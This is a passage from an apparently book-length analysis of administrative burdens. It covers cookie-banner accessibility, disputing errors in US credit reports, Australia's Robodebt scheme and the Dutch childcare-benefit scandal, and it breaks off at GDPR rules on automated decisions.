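A sighted visitor sees a banner at once, but a blind visitor using a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, hears it only when the software reaches it. Clarke and Mehrnezhad recorded what the popular screen reader NVDA would say on each site. It could read 95 per cent of the banners, but it announced only 39 per cent as soon as the page loaded. Only 37 per cent had a meaningful title to navigate by, and 42 per cent had buttons with descriptive labels. Without these, a user may have to listen through the page to find the banner and then guess what a button does. On one site in five, accepting the cookies damaged the page's landmarks, the markers that help screen-reader users move around. Banners that broke privacy rules also tended to be the least accessible. Because the test was automated, it counted obstacles but did not measure how much time users lose or how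 many mistakes they make as a result.

Age made little difference in the American experiment. Older participants were slightly less likely to close a banner without choosing, by about six percentage points for every 30 years of age, and no more or less likely to accept or refuse. But Farronato and colleagues recruited from an online panel with an average age of 38 and required everyone to install a browser extension, so the sample would not have included an 80-year-old who needs a grandchild's help to clear a banner.

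Their sample also excluded people who do not mainly speak English, so it provides no data on reading in a second language. At 150 words a minute instead of 250, McDonald and Cranor's estimate of 244 hours would rise to about 406, though slow readers are even less likely to try. The wording is difficult even in one's own language. *Senseful Consense* cites a survey of about 1,000 internet users in which many admitted that they did not understand cookie settings.

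Some people are in danger if they can be found. In June 2025 a gunman killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. According to an FBI affidavit, the man arrested for it had notebooks that listed websites selling people's addresses. Someone hiding from a violent former partner faces the same risk and has to get her address removed from every such site. If each of 500 brokers had a 99 per cent chance of deleting her record, about five would still have it. She may also have to keep her address out of the property and voter registers, which the deletion platform does not cover.

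## Correcting errors in a credit report

California's deletion platform does not cover much of what credit bureaus hold, and few people would want it to, because lenders are wary of applicants with no borrowing history. But people do need that history to be accurate. In the United States, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion each keep files on more than 200 million people, and each person is mostly responsible for finding mistakes in their own file and getting them corrected.

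### From a lender's computer to a credit score

Banks, car finance companies, student loan servicers and debt collectors send the bureaus an update on each account, usually every month, showing how much the customer owes and whether the last payment arrived on time. No law obliges lenders to report. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found that the 100 largest suppliers provided 76 per cent of the data.

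To put each account in the right person's file, a bureau's software compares names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. It cannot require all of them to match, because people move, marry and mistype digits. Matching that is too strict splits one person's history across several files, while matching that is too loose puts two people's accounts in one, which lawyers call a mixed file. Consumer lawyers have long objected that bureaus accept some matches when only seven of the nine Social Security digits agree.

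Suppose Maria Garcia has always paid her bills, but her file contains an unpaid loan that belongs to another Maria Garcia. A scoring formula uses the file to estimate how likely she is to miss payments, and the other woman's debt lowers her score. Lenders may then refuse her or charge her more. If the interest on a $25,000 car loan rises from 7 to 10 per cent, she pays about $36 more a month, or roughly $2,170 over the five years of the loan. She may also lose a flat or a job, since most landlords and employers screen applicants with background reports, according to the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021).

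### Why common surnames cause mixed files

The risk of a mix-up depends partly on how many other people have the same name. The CFPB cites census research from 2010 in which 26 surnames covered a quarter of Hispanic Americans, compared with 319 for a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans. Surnames are also more concentrated among Black and Asian Americans than among white Americans.

If the 26 surnames held by a quarter of Hispanic Americans were equally common, two random Hispanic Americans would share one of them with a probability of 0.25² ÷ 26, or about 1 in 420. The same calculation for the 319 surnames held by a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans gives about 1 in 5,100, which is 12 times smaller. But there were about four times as many non-Hispanic white Americans, so each had more potential matches. By this estimate, the average Hispanic American shared one of these surnames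 with about three times as many people in their own group as the average non-Hispanic white American did.

First names add to the problem. By one estimate, more than 25,000 people in the United States are named Maria Garcia. Even matching on name and full date of birth may not separate them. Eighty years contain about 29,000 dates, so if the Maria Garcias' birth dates were spread evenly over that period, each would share hers with nearly one other on average. A Social Security number or an address would usually tell them apart.

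TransUnion once sold a service that warned businesses if a customer's name matched one on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and it compared only names. A court found this method inadequate in a case brought by a woman named Cortez, whose file contained information showing that she was not the person on the list, but TransUnion kept using similar methods. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such a warning, and his wife had to buy the car. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained the same false warning. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to a business.

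The three big bureaus have tightened some of their rules for matching records to people. Since July 2017 they have accepted public records, such as bankruptcies, only if they include a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth. Matching by name alone is now more of a risk in the reports that smaller screening companies sell to landlords and employers.

### Disputing an entry

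The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to dispute information in their credit files. To use it, Maria must first see her reports. The bureaus offer them free every week on a shared website, but she must pass an identity check, which may be harder if her file contains another person's addresses. Many people look at their reports only after a refusal. A lender, landlord or employer who turns someone down because of a report must send them a notice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, told the Senate that this notice includes instructions for getting a free copy of the report and disputing errors.

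She then reads all three reports, because an error may appear in one but not the others. She has to recognise each account, which can be hard if a lender has sold the debt to a company she has never heard of.

Next she files a dispute with every bureau that has the error, with any evidence she has. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises contacting the lender as well. Writing only to the lender is a mistake, because she can sue it for a poor investigation only if a bureau has forwarded her dispute. If one loan is misreported in three bureaus' files, that adds at least three rounds to the formula for expected work, even before any dispute is rejected.

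The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, or 45 in some cases, such as when the consumer sends more evidence during those 30 days. It must correct or delete an entry that it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. It can dismiss a dispute as frivolous, but it has to tell the consumer why.

If the entry stays, Maria can add a short statement to her file, send better evidence, complain to the CFPB or sue. Each bureau took more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint in the most recent months covered by the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which runs to June 2025. After a 45-day investigation, that brings the total wait to more than three months, and by then somebody else will have rented the flat. If she sues, she will probably need a lawyer. She can recover her losses if the bureau was negligent. If it broke the law wilfully, she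 can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss.

### What "verified" can mean

The bureaus seldom settle disputes themselves. The CFPB found in 2012 that they passed 85 per cent of disputed items to the companies that had supplied the data, using e-OSCAR, an electronic exchange the bureaus built together. According to Cento Law, a firm that represents consumers, a bureau sends the lender a standard electronic form that reduces the dispute to short codes. Even if Maria wrote two pages about the other Maria Garcia and enclosed her driving licence, the lender may see only a code meaning "not his/hers", a few personal details and perhaps a line of text.

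In 2012 the system could not forward documents. The bureaus have since added that feature, and National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB to Investigate Consumer Credit Disputes* explains that they must forward all the relevant information they have about a dispute. Lenders must review it and investigate. But comparing the form with a computer record is still quicker than reading two pages and looking for a signed contract.

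"Verified" may therefore mean only that the lender's record matches the bureau's. If the lender sent a wrong figure last month, its computer probably still holds that figure, and the two records will agree. A mixed file is even harder to detect this way, because the lender's record may be accurate in showing that a Maria Garcia owes the money. The lender can find the mistake only by comparing the personal details closely enough to see that she is not the Maria Garcia disputing the debt.

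Courts have held that it is not always enough for a lender to check a dispute against its own computer records. The bank MBNA insisted that Linda Johnson was jointly responsible for a credit card account, while she said she was only allowed to use the card. Its staff compared her dispute with the bank's computerised summary and did not look for the original application. In 2004, a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against the bank because the law required a reasonable investigation. In 2025, many people still complained to the CFPB that credit bureaus had simply taken the lender's word.

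### How many reports contain errors

Counting disputes cannot show how common errors are, because most people never check their reports. Congress therefore ordered the FTC to study the reports of people who had not already complained. The main results, published in 2012, are dated, but the study's design is still the best available. Researchers recruited a representative sample of 1,001 Americans with credit files and helped them read their reports from all three bureaus. Participants used the normal legal process to dispute the errors they found. The scoring company FICO then rescored the reports, and the researchers compared the new scores with the original ones.

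| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found an error that could affect their credit score | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | about 20% |
| Had a credit score change | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, and so might borrow more cheaply | about 5% |

As the FTC pointed out, many of the corrections had no effect on the score. The Consumer Data Industry Association, the bureaus' trade body, prefers to quote the 5 per cent figure, as it still does on its website, while consumer groups usually quote the one in five. Both are correct, and the smaller figure estimates how many people might have been paying too much. But 5 per cent of 200 million people is 10 million, and the figure leaves out renters and job applicants who lost out because of an entry that barely changed their scores.

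The method could overcount or undercount errors. It would count an error if a bureau deleted a correct entry because the lender did not reply in time, and miss one if a bureau refused a justified dispute. In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants who had not got everything they asked for. Nearly 70 per cent still believed that at least one item was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Some were probably mistaken, but they had received help with reading their reports.

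Newer surveys provide weaker evidence. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, found in 2021 that 11 per cent of its volunteers had errors in their account information. In another project in 2024, 44 per cent of volunteers found a mistake and 27 per cent found one that could do serious harm. People who suspect an error are more likely to volunteer, and nobody checked the mistakes by disputing them. The figures do not show that reports have become less accurate since 2012, but they make it hard to believe that the problem has gone away.

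### More errors or more disputing

In *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, Sandler (2021) compared disputes across neighbourhoods, using a CFPB sample of about five million anonymous credit records from one bureau. Lenders must mark disputed accounts as such when they report them. Sandler counted these marks on accounts opened between 2012 and 2019 and grouped them by the racial make-up of the borrower's census tract, a small area used for the national census.

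| Majority group in the area | Car loans disputed | Student loans | Credit cards | Store cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Black | 2.8% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Asian | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

The trade body CDIA called the study misleading and objected that credit reports do not record race. That is true, but Sandler used the racial makeup of the neighbourhood, and a matching program can mix up the records of people with common names without any data on race.

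A better objection is that the data record disputes rather than errors. A mark appears only if a borrower notices an actual or apparent error and disputes it, and if the mark stays long enough to show up in a quarterly snapshot. Suppose that 8 per cent of car loans in white neighbourhoods had an error and 10 per cent of affected borrowers disputed it, which would give the observed 0.8 per cent. The 2.8 per cent in Black neighbourhoods could then mean that 28 per cent of loans had errors and borrowers disputed them at the same rate. It could equally mean that errors were just as common as in white neighbourhoods but 35 per cent of affected borrowers disputed them.

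Differences in credit scores may explain some of the gap in disputes between Black and white neighbourhoods. Borrowers with low scores are refused more often, and each refusal brings a notice and a free report. Disputers also tended to have low scores before they opened the disputed account. But when Sandler compared people of similar age and credit score in areas with similar incomes, the gap shrank only somewhat.

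Name matching does not explain the pattern well either. Disputes are most common in Black neighbourhoods and about equally common in Asian and white ones. If mixed files were the main cause, Hispanic neighbourhoods should have the most disputes, and Asian ones should have more than white ones. Hispanic and Asian borrowers may still have more mixed files but seldom dispute them, for example because of language barriers. Finding out would require repeating the FTC's study with enough people from each group, since all its participants checked their reports whether or not they expected an error.

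### Credit repair and copied letters

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, up from 3,187,900 in 2024 and about 352,400 in 2019. Credit and background reports accounted for 88 per cent of the 2025 total. Someone with one error can complain about all three credit bureaus and the lender in a single session, so these totals don't show how many people complained.

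The bureaus blame much of this growth on credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute bad entries, including accurate ones. According to Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*, the bureaus argue that such firms and automated tools have flooded the system with duplicates. The CFPB's current leadership agrees, and also blames social media influencers and AI.

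In 2025 the CFPB received about 43 complaints about credit and background reports per 1,000 residents of Georgia, but only 1.5 per 1,000 in Vermont. Errors are very unlikely to be nearly 30 times as common in Georgia. Lower credit scores there may explain part of the difference, but organised complaining probably explains much of it too.

The companies' responses to complaints support the bureaus' case less. Companies can return a complaint if they suspect fraud or the involvement of an undisclosed third party. In 2025 they returned about 533,000 for these reasons, or 9 per cent of those the CFPB sent them. One bureau made more than 90 per cent of the returns for suspected fraud. The other two receive much the same kinds of complaints, so either that bureau suspected fraud far too often or the other two missed a great deal of it.

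In 2021 the credit bureaus began to dismiss most complaints on the suspicion that third parties had sent them. The share that led to relief, usually a change to the report, fell from nearly 25 per cent in 2019 to under 2 per cent in 2021. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) records that, after the agency criticised the bureaus, TransUnion reported relief in most complaints in 2022 and Experian in nearly half. If nearly all the complaints had been baseless, reading them properly should not have made such a difference.

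Relief doesn't prove that there was an error. Deleting a small debt can be cheaper than investigating it, and credit repair firms rely on that. In June 2026 the CFPB reported that the three bureaus had closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. It also reported that companies had been using different definitions of the term. The number of corrected errors must be lower than 2.1 million, but nobody has established by how much.

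Copied wording is poor evidence that a complaint is false. Somebody with a real error may use a letter found online because it already cites the right law. The bureaus reuse text as well, and the CFPB's 2025 analysis tracked nearly identical answers that each bureau had sent more than 1,000 times. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) mentions that the bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and that people now have ChatGPT write their complaints. A chatbot can make each letter different, so this filter will increasingly catch honest people who copied a template and miss firms that use better software to write false complaints. Checking whether the account belongs to the person would catch false complaints however they are worded, but it costs more.

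### Enforcement in 2026

The legal duties have hardly changed, but the federal regulator, the CFPB, is doing less to enforce them and more to limit complaints. In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, it sued Experian for allegedly failing to investigate disputes properly and leaving in entries that Experian could not verify (Cento Law's *e-OSCAR*). In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its opinion that matching on names alone breaks the law, though the Act still requires "maximum possible accuracy", so courts can still reach the same conclusion. In August the CFPB proposed raising the size threshold above which it supervises companies that sell consumer reports. That would exempt smaller firms, including some that screen tenants, but not the three big bureaus.

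Since February 2026 the CFPB's website has told people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before they complain to the agency. According to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, they must wait more than 45 days after filing the dispute, and can't complain even then if it is still pending. They must also attest that their complaint is true. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus' trade body had also asked for a prominent warning that lying to a government agency can be a crime. In June the CFPB began requiring both an email address and a mobile phone number from anyone who opens an online account.

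Asking people to go to the bureau first is reasonable, since the Act sets out that order and a bureau can't correct an error it hasn't heard about, but it can be hard to prove that a dispute took place. The CFPB has announced that it will stop processing a complaint if the bureau reports no earlier dispute. In its 2025 analysis, about 90 per cent of people said they had already disputed the problem. Experian confirmed an earlier dispute at about the same rate, but Equifax did so in only about 37 per cent of cases and TransUnion in roughly 30 per cent. Some people surely ticked the box without having disputed anything, but differences in customers' honesty are unlikely to explain such a large gap between bureaus. A person with no copy of the original dispute could therefore have a complaint dropped because of the bureau's record-keeping.

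The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* accuses the CFPB of putting up barriers at the bureaus' request, and notes that the agency gave no evidence of widespread abuse and no way to distinguish abuse from a genuine complaint. The complaint figures do contain some evidence of abuse, but the lack of a way to distinguish it is a fair criticism. Staffing may matter more. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut the complaints team by 40 per cent from its size at the start of 2025, while complaints have doubled. Maria and state attorneys general can still sue under the Act.

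### The right to rectification in Europe

In the EU, Maria would rely on the GDPR, which gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. The bureau normally has a month to respond. While it checks a disputed entry, she can require it to restrict the data, which means it may store the entry but generally not use it or pass it on. In the United States, the entry stays in her report during the investigation, marked as disputed. A European bureau that corrects an entry must also inform those who received the old version, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the bureau refuses to correct the entry, she can complain free of charge to a data protection authority or go to court.

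It is less clear who must prove whether the loan is Maria's. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for the accuracy of their data and requires them to be able to demonstrate it, which suggests that the burden falls on the bureau. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2025 that a person who asks for a correction may have to supply the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them. The case concerned a transgender refugee whom a Hungarian register had recorded as female. The court accepted that the authority could ask him for evidence, but not for proof of surgery.

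National courts can be stricter. Germany's Federal Administrative Court decided in 2022 that a man who wanted a different date of birth in the population register had to prove that the new date was right, and that doubts about the old one were not enough. Maria's case is different because she wants the credit bureau to remove a loan, not replace it with another entry. The bureau can reasonably ask for her identity card and past addresses, but hardly for proof that she never signed a contract she has never seen.

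As written, American law is more generous to Maria than European law when there is too little evidence to settle the dispute, because the bureau must delete what it cannot verify. But a lender can often prevent the deletion by finding the loan in its own computer. A European bureau will usually ask the lender too, just as the wage database waited for Leyla's old employer, but in the meantime Maria can keep the disputed loan from counting against her.

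## Disproving automated debts and fraud suspicions in Australia and the Netherlands

In Australia between 2015 and 2019, people who could not explain a mismatch in government records ended up in debt to the government under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. In the Netherlands, parents whom the tax service suspected of fraud had to repay years of childcare benefit. Both governments have since apologised, and in late 2026 both were still paying compensation, which people had to apply for.

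### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker, usually as one figure for the July-to-June tax year. Centrelink's parent department had long matched the two records to find people who had reported too little.

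Before Robodebt, a mismatch only led to an inquiry. Officials picked about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies, according to the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years with as little staff time as possible. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week.

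The letter told the recipient to go online and check the annual figure. Anyone who disputed it had to enter their pay in detail and upload payslips or bank statements. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. For each fortnight in which this average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department added up the overpayments, often added a 10 per cent penalty, and demanded the total. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or send debt collectors.

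Agreeing with the letter was risky too. Many people confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it.

Suppose a student receives income support from July to December, finishes her degree and starts a job in January. By the end of June she has earned A$26,000, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She has reported everything truthfully.

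| | 13 fortnights, July to December | 13 fortnights, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Pay according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparently unreported pay | A$1,000 | None |

In a simplified, invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no pay, she was entitled to the full A$500 and owes nothing. With pay of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The penalty raises the alleged debt to A$6,435.

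Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay hardly varies over the period, and few people who move in and out of benefits have such steady pay. A report to the Royal Commission, described in The Conversation, found that averaging worked especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

### Looking for old payslips

Someone who claims that another person owes them money normally has to prove it. Under Robodebt, the department needed only a recipient's total annual income to claim a debt, and the recipient had to prove what she had earned each fortnight, up to five years earlier. This shifted the burden of proof from an agency with the legal power to obtain employers' records to a person without that power.

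The department's own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. Some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The student would have needed bank statements or proof of her starting date, because no employer issues a payslip for a fortnight in which somebody did not work. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements.

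Staff designing the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Officers who spoke to recipients had instructions to send them back to the website. This comes close to sludge even in Thaler's strict sense, which requires bad intentions, although the motive was to save money. The website sometimes failed, and people had trouble uploading their documents.

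Many people never took part in the dispute. The department wrote to former recipients at old postal addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so it could expect to use averaging on most of the others. By 27 January 2017 it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process. While a Nebraskan who misses a letter can lose future health insurance, an Australian could end up with a debt for money they had properly received and spent years before.

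The department defended averaging as a last resort, saying it had given people a chance to supply better information and that, when they did not, the tax figure was the best evidence it had. But the department could have asked the employer, as its officers used to, and a person's silence does not show which months they worked. A lawyer interviewed by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, said that nobody can be satisfied about a particular past fortnight by averaging a figure for the year.

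Some recipients had been overpaid. Earnings can be irregular, and pay periods do not always match Centrelink's fortnights, so honest people make mistakes in their reports. The Royal Commission accepted this but questioned how many of the real overpayments were large enough to justify demanding money years later. Earlier reviews had probably found most of the overpaid money, because officers had started with the files most likely to show an overpayment.

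### Illegal from the start

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

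People sometimes won appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department then recalculated the debt of the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so later appellants could not easily find out that someone had already won with the same argument. The law required the government to give due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The Royal Commission found that the department should have referred these rulings to the Department of Social Services, which could have considered an appeal. It also found that the department should not have disregarded the rulings and continued averaging.

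Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato eventually took the government to the Federal Court. The government reduced Masterton's debt to zero, so the court did not rule on it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the court ruled the same in Amato's case. That month the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and in 2020 it promised refunds.

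According to the final figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

The Royal Commission concluded in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both former senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for the cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The agency did not refer either for prosecution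 because it did not have enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman had declared the debts accurate based on the available information, and ministers cited the report for two years against anyone who complained. A recipient who argued in 2018 that the method was illegal therefore had to dispute both the computer's calculation and the findings of the official whose job was to investigate such complaints.

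### Registering for compensation

In 2021 the court approved a first settlement of A$112 million, which people received without having to register. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two recipients sought to reopen the case, and in June 2026 Beach approved up to A$475 million more in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion for the scheme.

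This time people had to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave them until 6 March 2026 and warned that anyone who did not register would get nothing. Beach later included people who had registered by 15 May. About 34 per cent of those covered by the case had registered. One objector pointed out that many of the others were poor or vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to do anything, since the first settlement had not required it. Beach agreed that many might struggle with any kind of bureaucracy, but considered registration appropriate because the new settlement was more complex.

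Those who registered choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People from whom the government recovered money they did not owe get A$1,750 without providing evidence. People who never repaid anything, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount recovered, get A$1,000, but only if they can show that the false debt caused them loss. An individual assessment can bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but the claimant has to document the harm. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027 and individual payments should start in mid-2028.

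The government already knows whom it took money from and is giving that information to the law firm running the scheme, so it could have paid many people automatically. But paying A$1,750 to each of the 381,000 people from whom it recovered money would have cost about A$667 million, more than the compensation fund holds. The payments can be this large partly because most people did not register.

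The settlement also pays nothing to people who answered the letter with their own income details, if the department then based its decision on those details. This makes legal sense because the department never raised an averaged debt against them, but someone who spent days finding five-year-old payslips gets no compensation for the work. Recipients still on benefits don't have to report the settlement payment as income, but they do have to report changes in their bank balance.

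### The Dutch childcare benefit

Dutch parents who work or study can get a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax service pays it in advance, based on the parents' forecasts of their income and childcare hours, and settles the difference after the year ends. Parents must report changes in their circumstances or face a bill later.

From 2013 the tax service used a risk-scoring model to decide which applications to examine. Its developers trained it on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of a high score, so they began each check without knowing why the application was under suspicion.

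One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, which the tax service could establish without using nationality to predict mistakes. The tax service should also have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. The authority fined it €2.75 million in December 2021. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the tax service had been more likely to check parents of foreign origin. It considered the difference large enough to presume discrimination, so in an individual complaint the burden of proof would fall on the tax service rather than the parent.

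The model was only one cause of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because officials investigated entire childminding agencies and stopped benefits for every parent who used them. The National Ombudsman examined one such case in 2017 and found that the tax service had treated 232 families too harshly. Because officials stopped the money before asking for evidence, parents had to pay for childcare themselves or give up work while they tried to clear their names.

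Demands for repayment caused most of the financial harm. Suppose that a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers €8,000 (80 per cent) and the parent pays €2,000. If she pays only €1,800 because of a bookkeeping error, the real cost is €9,800 and the correct benefit is €7,840, so a proportionate correction would require her to repay €160. The tax service instead demanded the whole €8,000, because it held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share had no right to any benefit. Over several years such demands could reach tens of thousands of euros. Parents whose conduct officials labelled deliberate or grossly negligent also could not get an affordable repayment plan.

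Parents often did not know what they had to disprove. The tax service told them evidence was missing without saying which documents it wanted, and did not always process what they sent. When parents obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many pages. Going to court rarely helped, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

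### Compensation in the Netherlands

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for compensation, and about 69,500 did, according to a progress report in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. A caseworker then assessed each case by examining the records and hearing the parent's account. An agency letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, calls the completion of these assessments at the end of 2025 a milestone.

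Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. About 60 per cent received exactly that, and the average was about €40,400, according to figures from the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Payments had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, which implies that the government recognised roughly 42,000 parents, or about six in ten of those who applied. The government has also cancelled debts to public bodies and paid off arrears to private creditors. Families that used every scheme except the one for additional damages received about €117,500 on average, according to another document in Officiële bekendmakingen.

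Parents who lost more than this can claim additional damages, and much of the work now lies in making these claims. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, reports just over 20,000 claims, with about 26,000 expected. Parents can choose either standard amounts for particular kinds of harm or an individual calculation. Those who choose the individual calculation must make it plausible that losing the benefit caused, say, the sale of a house, and must show how much money that cost them. The events may be more than ten years old, and a parent who lost a home and then moved several times is unlikely to have kept every letter.

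The committee that originally handled these claims would have taken another ten to twenty years. The government hopes the newer routes will let it finish by the end of 2027, but by July only about 75 parents had signed a settlement under MijnHerstel, a route that offers standard amounts and had been running for half a year. MijnHerstel does spare parents some work, because those who did not choose a route by 1 September 2026 were assigned to it by default and kept their claim.

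Making proof easier also risks compensating people who were not entitled to it. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The government had recognised these parents partly because the tax service could not show that it had written to them before stopping their benefit. The state secretary, Sandra Palmen, replied that postal records can show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent answered it. That is a good reason not to treat the records as proof, but it does not show how many of the 20,000 were entitled to compensation. If NRC were right about all of them, the minimum payments alone would come to €600 million. Palmen refused to reopen the cases because every parent would have to go through the assessment again. The government has thus chosen to risk paying some people too much, after years in which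 the tax service risked paying too little.

The benefit still depends on parents' forecasts. People reported about 900,000 changes in income, childcare costs or rent between January and October 2025 through a digital service for housing, childcare and other benefits, according to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen. Indra in Rotterdam understandably held back a correct application for a week. Technical problems had delayed new decision letters that explain more fully how the tax service calculates a benefit.

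### Who forgives a mistake

Sofia Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, argues that automation removes the forgiveness that officials could offer. Everybody makes mistakes on forms with difficult wording and short deadlines, but people who are ill, poor, bereaved or bad at reading make more of them. An official at a counter could sometimes see what had happened and overlook a first mistake. Software applies the rule whatever the circumstances, which mainly harms the people who most needed forgiveness. Her examples include MiDAS, a Michigan system that was more likely than a human official to treat small mistakes in unemployment claims as signs of fraud.

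She defines empathy as the ability to understand a situation from several perspectives, and she does not want officials to make exceptions whenever they feel sorry for someone. She would require empathy at two points. Before automating a service, an agency should find out what different users need and whether it should automate at all. After a decision, it should consider circumstances that the software missed and, within limits, forgive mistakes made in good faith.

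One objection is that an official who can forgive can also choose whom to forgive. A parent who speaks fluent Dutch and knows how to sound respectful may get a second chance that another parent does not. Ranchordás acknowledges that empathy has long been controversial in law and cites the worry that it makes decisions inconsistent. In the Dutch scandal, officials used their discretion in a biased way without a model directing them. After finding suspected fraud among a group of Ghanaian applicants, they searched the records for everyone with Ghanaian nationality. Investigators could establish that a model used nationality because its inputs leave a record, but an official's prejudice may not leave one.

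The two scandals also support her argument less well than they first seem to. Human officials handled the Dutch files, and human judges upheld the demands for full repayment. They were unforgiving because of how they read the law, which had no general hardship clause until 2020. In Australia, the officers whom Robodebt replaced had mostly been establishing facts. The student in the example had made no mistake that needed forgiving, but she did need somebody to ring her employer and ask when she started.

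Some forgiveness can be written into the rules. A benefits agency can ignore small differences, reclaim only the amount overpaid and waive the penalty for a first mistake. In 2018, France adopted a rule that generally protects people from a penalty if they correct a first error made in good faith. Software can apply such rules to everyone equally, which answers much of the objection about favouritism. But a written rule will not cover every misfortune, so people also need a way to reach an official who can depart from it.

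### Human review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

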